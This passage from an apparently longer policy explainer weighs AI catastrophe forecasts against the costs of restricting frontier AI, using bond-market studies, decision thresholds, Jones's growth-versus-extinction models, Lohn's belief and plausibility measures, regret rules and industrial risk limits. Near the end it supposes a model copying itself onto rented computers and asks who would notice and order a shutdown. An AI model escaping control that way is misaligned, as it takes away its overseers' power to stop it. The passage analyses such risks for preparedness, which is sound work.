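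Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, also found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell around the dates of 30 AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, the result was statistically significant within 15 trading days of a release but not within 30. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download.

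The simplest theory is that when investors see AI improve, they become less worried about extinction, less hopeful about abundance, or more pessimistic about growth. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release would have lowered investors' estimate of the annual chance of extinction or limitless abundance by 0.098 percentage points. Thirty such falls add up to almost 3 points, so investors would have had to start with an estimate of at least 3 percent. It is hard to believe that bond investors thought the chance was that high in 2022.

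Other explanations don't require this. Uncertainty about AI may lead people to save more as a precaution. Kung and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth would raise tax revenue much more than government spending, which would make government bonds safer and lower their yields. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which the risk-free rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2 to 11 percent. The six researchers in Mint's article are also weak evidence against the theory, because all of them take the risk seriously but four still save for retirement or have left their financial plans unchanged.

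A saver therefore can't use interest rates to check whether 10 percent is right, but can use them to choose a more cautious return than 5 percent for the calculation. At a real rate of 2.75 percent, a 10 percent risk of extinction per decade leaves an expected return of 1.7 percent a year. With a 65 percent risk by 2050, the expected return until then would be about −1.6 percent a year. The saver would break even, in expected money, at a risk of about 24 percent per decade.

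## A government's decision: whether to restrict frontier AI

A saver can only adapt to the risk of an AI disaster, but a government might be able to reduce it. For example, a group of governments might consider a rule for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The rule would bar companies from training or releasing anything stronger than today's best systems until those systems had passed new safety tests, which would delay progress by about a year. The governments would have to decide whether the reduction in risk was worth the delay.

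### The decision threshold

Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe without the restriction, *f* the fraction of that risk the restriction removes, *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens, and *C* the cost of the restriction, including the benefits it delays. The restriction is worth having if

*p* × *f* × *L* > *C*

Dividing both sides by *f* × *L* gives the decision threshold, the probability above which restricting is the better choice:

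*p*\* = *C* / (*f* × *L*)

A catastrophe that killed a tenth of the world's 8.2 billion people would kill 820 million. A restriction that removed a tenth of the risk would save 164,000 lives on average if the probability of the catastrophe were 0.2 percent, 1.64 million if it were 2 percent, and 16.4 million if it were 20 percent.

The harm from a delay is harder to estimate, so the figures here are invented. About 60 million people die each year. If the delayed models would have led to treatments that prevent 1 percent of those deaths, a year's delay would result in 600,000 more deaths. Suppose the world also loses $880 billion in income. At $2.2 million per death, the rate the Forecasting Research Institute uses, that loss is equivalent to another 400,000 deaths. The total harm is then equivalent to a million deaths, and the threshold is 1,000,000 / (0.1 × 820,000,000), or 1.2 percent.

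Advisers whose estimates of the risk differ by a factor of ten can still agree on the restriction. Those who put the risk at 2 and 20 percent should both recommend it, while one who puts the risk at 0.2 percent should recommend against it. The expected number of lives saved also depends on how well the restriction works, as the table shows.

| Probability of catastrophe | Restriction removes 1% of the risk | Removes 10% | Removes 50% |
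|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 16,400 | 164,000 | 820,000 |
| 2% | 164,000 | 1.64 million | 8.2 million |
| 20% | 1.64 million | 16.4 million | 82 million |

With a loss of a million lives, the restriction fails everywhere in the top row and passes everywhere in the bottom row. In the middle row, where the probability of disaster is 2 percent, it passes only if it removes at least 6 percent of the risk. LEAP's experts gave 2 percent by 2050, so someone who accepts their forecast should spend more time arguing about the restriction's effectiveness, *f*, than about the probability, *p*.

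There is much less evidence about *f*. The Delphi experts thought pragmatic measures would cut the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by more than two-fifths, from 21.5 to 12 percent, but they had no particular law in mind. If only some countries adopted the restriction, development might move to less careful companies elsewhere, and *f* could be negative. In that case, a higher probability of catastrophe would strengthen the case against the restriction.

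A year's delay could also lead to more than a million deaths, because AI might protect people from other disasters. LEAP's experts put the probability of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2050 at 4.2 percent, which leaves roughly 2.2 percent for causes other than AI, or 0.09 percent a year. If better AI would halve that risk, a year's delay would add 380,000 expected deaths and raise the threshold to 1.7 percent. But counting the people who would never be born after an extinction lowers the threshold, possibly by a lot.

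### Jones's models of growth and extinction

In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) studies a similar choice, in which the danger is extinction and the benefit is economic growth. He asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. Markus' Academy (2023), an online lecture series, summarizes two of his models, in which a planner acting for everyone decides whether to use AI.

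The basic trade-off needs only three quantities. Let *g* be the yearly growth in consumption while people use AI, *δ* the yearly chance that AI kills everyone, and *v* the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of AI makes people richer by *g* from then on, but has a chance *δ* of costing them lives worth *v*. The planner should therefore continue as long as

*g* > *δ* × *v*

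If AI brings growth of 10 percent a year and a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, and a year of life is worth six years of consumption (*v* = 6), the gain is 10 and the loss is 1 × 6 = 6, so the planner uses AI. As people get richer, *v* rises because they have more to lose and each additional purchase matters less to them. When *v* reaches 10, the loss equals the gain and the planner switches AI off, which in this simple version ends both the growth and the danger.

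How soon that happens depends on *γ*, which appeared in the formula for interest rates and measures how quickly extra spending loses its value. If *γ* is 1, which economists call log utility, the planner uses AI for 40 years. There is a 33 percent chance that AI has killed everyone by then, but if it hasn't, people are 55 times richer. If *γ* is 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when people are 57 percent richer and the accumulated risk of extinction is about 4 percent. Both cases use the same forecasts of growth and extinction, so two people who agree about AI could still disagree about when to stop it because they disagree about how much another car or holiday benefits someone who is already rich.

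Jones finds an important exception if AI also helps people live longer. Extra wealth matters less the richer a person is, but extra years of life can be compared directly with the years that extinction would take away. If AI would raise someone's remaining life from 40 years to 80, their expected years of life increase at any immediate extinction risk below 50 percent. This calculation covers only people who are already alive.

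Small technical choices can affect the results too. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* uses Jones's model to ask how long a pause should last. According to an August 2025 correction, the code had stopped at solutions that were better than nearby ones but not the best overall. With the code corrected, a pause is optimal in the model under some assumptions for which the original code had missed it.

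*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) considers spending on safety instead of stopping AI. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over 20 years, that amount is about 5 percent of GDP a year, which would be justified if it removed the whole risk. If the spending removed only a tenth of the risk, 0.5 percent would be justified. In most scenarios in his full model, Jones finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is worthwhile even without counting future generations.

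*Preventing the terminator scenario*, from Klement's investment newsletter, presents a model in which the main recommended spending is about four times American defense spending. If the assumed risk is halved, the recommendation falls to 8.3 percent of GDP. If the risk stays the same but the spending removes a fifth of it instead of half, the recommendation falls to 5.9 percent. Here too, a government needs to know how well its spending would work about as much as it needs to know the size of the danger.

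Jones supports his argument with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. At $10 million per life, avoiding that risk was worth $30,000 per person, but the country gave up only about $2,600 per person. Perhaps it should have done much more, or perhaps $10 million is too high for this calculation, since it comes largely from studies of small risks, such as the extra pay people accept for dangerous jobs. A person who wants $1,000 to accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death may be unable to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right amount was.

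### Whether the percentages belong in policy at all

Narayanan and Kapoor think a government should not put any of the published percentages into such a formula. They first made the case in 2024 and reissued it in October 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They write that if they announced an 80 percent chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would take it seriously without seeing the evidence.

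Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is about what a government owes its citizens. A government that restricts AI must be able to justify the restriction to the people it forces to comply, whereas someone who publishes odds on a horse race needn't explain them, because people can ignore them. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal democracy shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They give the example of a ban on releasing models that anyone can download. Most of the loss would fall on the people and companies who benefit from those models, and the government would have to persuade them to accept it to guard against a speculative danger.

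Narayanan and Kapoor point out that forecasters have no suitable past cases and no theory for deducing the risk from AI like the one scientists have for asteroids. They don't object to companies or individuals using forecasts about AI in their own decisions, and they accept that waiting for concrete evidence could mean waiting too long.

One reply is that a government's decision implies a probability even if the government refuses to state one. If it accepts the figures above for cost and effectiveness and still rejects the restriction, it is acting as if the probability were below 1.2 percent. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that doing nothing requires no assumptions. But Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a jury can acquit someone without believing he is probably innocent, because it finds the evidence too weak to justify punishment. Similarly, a government might think a wrongful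 restriction is worse than a failure to act that does as much damage. The disagreement would then be partly about how much proof a government needs before it uses force, which a better forecast wouldn't settle.

Another reply, from the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus in *p(doom)*, is that being unable to estimate a danger well doesn't make anyone safe from it. He writes that nobody can put a precise probability on a disaster from synthetic biology either, yet people still take precautions. He also points to the 1970s, when people ridiculed warnings about the climate. But climate scientists had physics and measurements to support them, so their success is weak evidence for warnings that have neither. Other frightening predictions have turned out wrong.

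Marcus's argument about delay is stronger. Waiting is also a choice, and the harm it does depends on whether the government could still act later. The government can lift an unnecessary restriction after a year, though that year is lost, but it can't recall a dangerous model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

The two sides have less to disagree about when a measure's burden is small. Suppose a duty to test models and report incidents imposes a burden equivalent to losing 10,000 lives and removes only 1 percent of the risk. Its threshold is 10,000 / 8.2 million, or 0.12 percent, so even someone who puts the risk at 0.2 percent should support it. The government would only have to persuade people that the risk is more than about 1 in 800, without defending a particular forecast.

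### Separating evidence from ignorance

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposes asking experts for more than a probability. Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. You might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3, the share among the sides you have seen. But only one of the six sides definitely has a star, which gives a "Belief" of 1/6. Two sides definitely have no star, so as many as four could have one, which gives a "Plausibility" of 4/6. The gap between the two is due to the three sides you haven't seen.

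Lohn therefore wants experts to divide 100 percent among certainty that a catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). Belief is *C*, Plausibility is *C* + *I*, and the probability is *C* / (*C* + *N*). (Here *C* no longer means cost.) Two experts could both give the 2 percent in our example with very different answers:

| Expert | Certain it will happen | Certain it won't | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
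|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed | 2% | 98% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Mostly ignorant | 0.2% | 9.8% | 90% | 2% | 90.2% |

The well-informed expert's estimate is above the 1.2 percent threshold on every measure. The mostly ignorant expert's Belief is far below the threshold and their Plausibility is far above it. This gap shows that research could change the second expert's mind, but Lohn gives no rule for what a government should do in the meantime.

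Policymakers can get these answers by asking how probable the catastrophe is, how strong the evidence is that it will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Lohn shows that the skeptics and the worried group in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration could have had the same Belief in a catastrophe, although their initial probabilities differed by a factor of 250. In that case they would disagree only about the evidence against it and about how much they didn't know.

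Combining experts' estimates is harder. Lohn considers two experts, one 15 percent certain of catastrophe and the other 20 percent certain. If both assign their remaining weight to ignorance, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 1 − (0.85 × 0.8), or 32 percent. If both instead assign it to safety, they agree on catastrophe with weight 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, agree on safety with weight 0.68, and conflict with weight 0.29. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the remainder, which gives a Belief of 0.03 / 0.71, or 4.2 percent. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, so Belief is 3 percent and Plausibility is 32 percent.

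All these results are above 1.2 percent. But if the restriction cost ten times as much, the threshold would be 12 percent, and the method used to combine the experts' judgments could determine whether the government should restrict frontier AI. Lohn accepts that the methods can produce strange and varied results, and that experts may be no better at judging the strength of evidence than at judging probabilities.

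### Ranges and regrets

A government could also work with a range of probabilities, such as 0.2 to 20 percent. The restriction then saves between 164,000 and 16.4 million expected lives. The million lives it is expected to lose fall within that range, so the range alone doesn't settle whether to restrict. A cautious government might restrict if the top of the probability range is above the threshold, while one that dislikes interfering might wait until the bottom is too. Under the cautious rule, however, one very worried expert can determine the policy by raising the top of the range.

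Minimizing the largest regret is a compromise between these rules. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice one could have made with full knowledge. In lives, the regrets are:

| If the probability is really | Regret from restricting | Regret from not restricting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 836,000 | 0 |
| 2% | 0 | 640,000 |
| 20% | 0 | 15.4 million |

The largest regret from restricting is 836,000 lives, and the largest from not restricting is 15.4 million, so the government should restrict. If it could rule out every probability of disaster above 2 percent, the largest regret from not restricting would fall to 640,000 lives, less than the 836,000 from restricting, and the government should not restrict.

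With two options, this rule gives the same answer as acting on the midpoint of the range. For a range of 0.2 to 20 percent, the midpoint is 10.1 percent, above the threshold of 1.2 percent. Lowering the top of the range to 2 percent brings the midpoint down to 1.1 percent, just below the threshold. So although a government that uses this rule seems to avoid choosing a probability, it still relies on one, which depends entirely on which extreme estimates it takes seriously.

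If the government ignored probabilities and compared only outcomes, it would always restrict, because failing to prevent a catastrophe that the restriction would have stopped loses 820 million lives, while restricting needlessly loses one million. By the same reasoning, it would have to spend enormous sums on defense against aliens, an example from Narayanan and Kapoor.

### Thresholds first, then research

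Aryeh Englander, a graduate student at the University of Maryland when Marcus wrote his essay, suggested starting at the other end. In an email that Marcus quotes and a longer comment below the essay, he argues that P(doom) matters only as it relates to specific decisions. His method goes roughly as follows:

1. Find the probabilities at which the decision would change.
2. Collect a plausible range of estimates.
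3. If the whole range is on one side of the threshold, stop. Otherwise, decide whether more research is worth its cost.
4. If it is, divide the problem into smaller questions, give each to the relevant experts, and repeat.

The restriction is worthwhile if the probability of a catastrophe of this size is above 1.2 percent. The 2022 tournament's superforecasters put that probability at 0.73 percent by 2050, LEAP's experts at 2 percent, and the tournament's AI experts at 5 percent. These estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, so the government can't stop at the third step. If the restriction cost a quarter as much, the threshold would be 0.3 percent, and all three groups should support the restriction.

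The government can also calculate the value of more research. Suppose it considers 0.2, 2 and 20 percent equally likely to be the right figure. The average is 7.4 percent, so restricting now saves about 6.1 million expected lives, or 5.1 million after subtracting the cost. Learning the right figure would help only if it were 0.2 percent, because the government would then avoid a net loss of 836,000 lives by not restricting. The chance of that is one in three, so the information is worth about 279,000 lives.

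That is a lot, but research takes time. If the benefit of the restriction is spread evenly over the 24 years to 2050, each year of waiting loses about 250,000 expected lives. Waiting a year for a study would lose nearly everything the study could gain, even if it found the right answer. The government would do better to restrict first and do the study while the restriction is in place.

Waiting to learn more makes more sense if the uncertainty is about how well the restriction would work. Suppose everyone accepts a 2 percent chance of disaster, but the restriction is equally likely to remove 1 or 19 percent of that risk. Learning which figure is right is worth 418,000 lives, because half the time it would prevent a nearly useless restriction, while a year of waiting loses only about 68,000. Effectiveness is also easier to study than the chance of something that has never happened. For instance,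 researchers could check whether companies moved their work abroad after earlier rules.

### What other industries treat as intolerable

In an MIT Sloan press release about the Delphi study, Neil Thompson, the director of MIT FutureTech, said that a 10 percent risk of catastrophe would be intolerable in nuclear power and aviation. A 10 percent risk over five years is about 2.1 percent a year. Both industries have numerical limits and goals, but these measure different things.

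Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), proposes that the risk of an industrial accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if it is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Thompson's 10 percent is about a hundred times higher. LEAP's 2 percent by 2050 is about 0.08 percent a year, four times the limit for 50 deaths, and LEAP's event would kill at least 800 million people. By this standard, the risk would be intolerable even if it were much lower than the Delphi experts estimate.

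But the British limit applies to a single site, while the AI forecasts cover the whole world, and small risks at many sites can add up to a large one. American regulators, for example, aim to keep the chance of severe damage to a nuclear reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 a year. If all of the world's roughly 440 reactors were at that level, the chance of at least one severely damaged core in five years would be about 20 percent.

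Core damage isn't always a catastrophe, but the Delphi study's definition of one includes any loss above $100 billion. Official estimates put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident well above that, and Belarus put its own losses from Chernobyl at $235 billion over 30 years. Two such accidents in about 70 years of nuclear power correspond to a 13 percent chance of at least one in any five years. Some countries gave up nuclear power after those accidents, but many kept it. Thompson's claim is therefore clearly right if the catastrophe is a million deaths, but doubtful if it is a financial loss.

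Aviation regulators limit the chance of any one failure that would normally destroy an airliner to about one in a billion per hour of flight. Over five years of nonstop flight, that chance would add up to about 0.004 percent. Engineers can support such small numbers because they test the parts and have records of millions of flights. A regulator who applied the same limit to AI would have no comparable way to show whether a company had met it.

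There are also limits on the risk to individuals. The Health and Safety Executive considers a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year, or 100 micromorts, intolerable for members of the public. LEAP's forecast implies at least 80 micromorts a year, a minimum just below the limit. A 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade is equivalent to a yearly risk about 105 times the limit. Even when a risk is below the limit, British companies must reduce it unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

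A limit on tolerable risk differs from the decision threshold. It rules out an activity that exceeds it, however large the benefits, but a government can't use it to determine whether a particular restriction would reduce the risk.

### The Lancet Commission's healthy years

Governments have to compare AI with other threats that need money and attention. In October 2026, a commission of 35 experts published such a comparison in the medical journal The Lancet. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* reports that the commission found two threats that could cause extinction, nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI. Despite its name, the AI category also covers loss of control over AI systems that nobody meant to use for harm, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*.

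The commission measures harm in disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs), each equal to one lost year of healthy life. Dying 40 years early counts as 40 DALYs, and living for ten years with a condition that takes away a fifth of a person's health counts as two. The World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* explains that the commission compares a plausible best scenario with a plausible worst one for each threat, and counts the difference in expected DALYs from 2025 to 2100. The commission calls these losses "amenable", meaning policy could prevent them.

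The figure for malicious AI is 10.4 billion healthy years, about the same as for obesity or natural pandemics. UA.News' *AI and nuclear war could lead to the extinction of humanity* gives 1.89 billion for limiting global warming to about 1.8°C instead of 4.4°C. The commission can base its obesity estimate on records of people who are already ill, but its AI estimate is theoretical. It acknowledges "wide divergence" among the forecasters it consulted.

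The total also doesn't show what kind of disaster the commission has in mind. If each death means 40 lost healthy years, a total of 10.4 billion could represent either a 3 percent chance of extinction or a 32 percent chance of losing a tenth of humanity. A health ministry might prepare for these two risks very differently.

The measure is close to the left side of the decision rule, *p* × *f* × *L*, because it counts only the harm that policy could prevent. Ibrahim Abubakar, a member of the commission, told reporters that it shows governments the scale of change they can achieve. But it reflects the combined effect of everything that separates a good future from a bad one, not the effect of any single law. At 2 percent, our restriction would save 1.64 million lives, or about 66 million healthy years, which is 0.6 percent of the commission's figure for AI. A government would still have to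 compare that with what the same sacrifice could achieve against obesity, where it would have better evidence that its policies work.

### Capability tests and incidents as triggers

A government can decide now to restrict frontier AI later, if a model shows a particular dangerous ability. AI companies have adopted voluntary policies of this kind, known as if-then commitments. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests for these abilities as tripwires rather than forecasts, because nobody has to predict when a model will reach the threshold.

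The test described earlier has a 10 percent chance of raising the forecast from 2 to 11 percent and a 90 percent chance of lowering it to 1 percent. Restricting immediately has a net benefit of 640,000 expected lives. Restricting only after a bad result has a net benefit of about 800,000, because in most cases the world avoids the losses that restriction causes. This advantage depends on the government acting quickly after a bad result. If a late start lost a quarter of the gross benefit, the net benefit of waiting would fall to about 580,000, and restricting immediately would be better.

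Mengesha and colleagues doubt that governments are ready to act that fast. Companies set different thresholds, and outsiders can't reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. If a model copied itself onto rented computers today, a government would need to know who would notice, which agency was in charge, and whether it had the legal power to order a shutdown. Preparing for this would sacrifice much less than a year's delay. In a pilot study by Mengesha and colleagues, mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried. They had rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, mostly by their own judgment, so the ranking is tentative.

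Official planning can still depend on a percentage. Britain's national security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. Converted to a yearly rate, LEAP's 2 percent is about 80 times that threshold. But the assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, so it might not include a danger that experts expect in the 2030s.

The triggers in use in 2026 were mostly things that officials or companies could observe. The if-then commitments depend on what a model can do, and the laws with a 50-death threshold depend on harm, so neither requires agreement on P(doom). The US order in June applied to two named models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, rather than to every system above some estimated risk. The attack on Hugging Face in July gave investigators a record of the actions of about 700 agents, which is much closer to the evidence Narayanan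 and Kapoor ask for than a survey of opinions is. Estimates of P(doom) had their effect earlier in the process. Narayanan and Kapoor reissued their essay because they thought talk of P(doom) was driving public debate and policymakers' attention more than ever.
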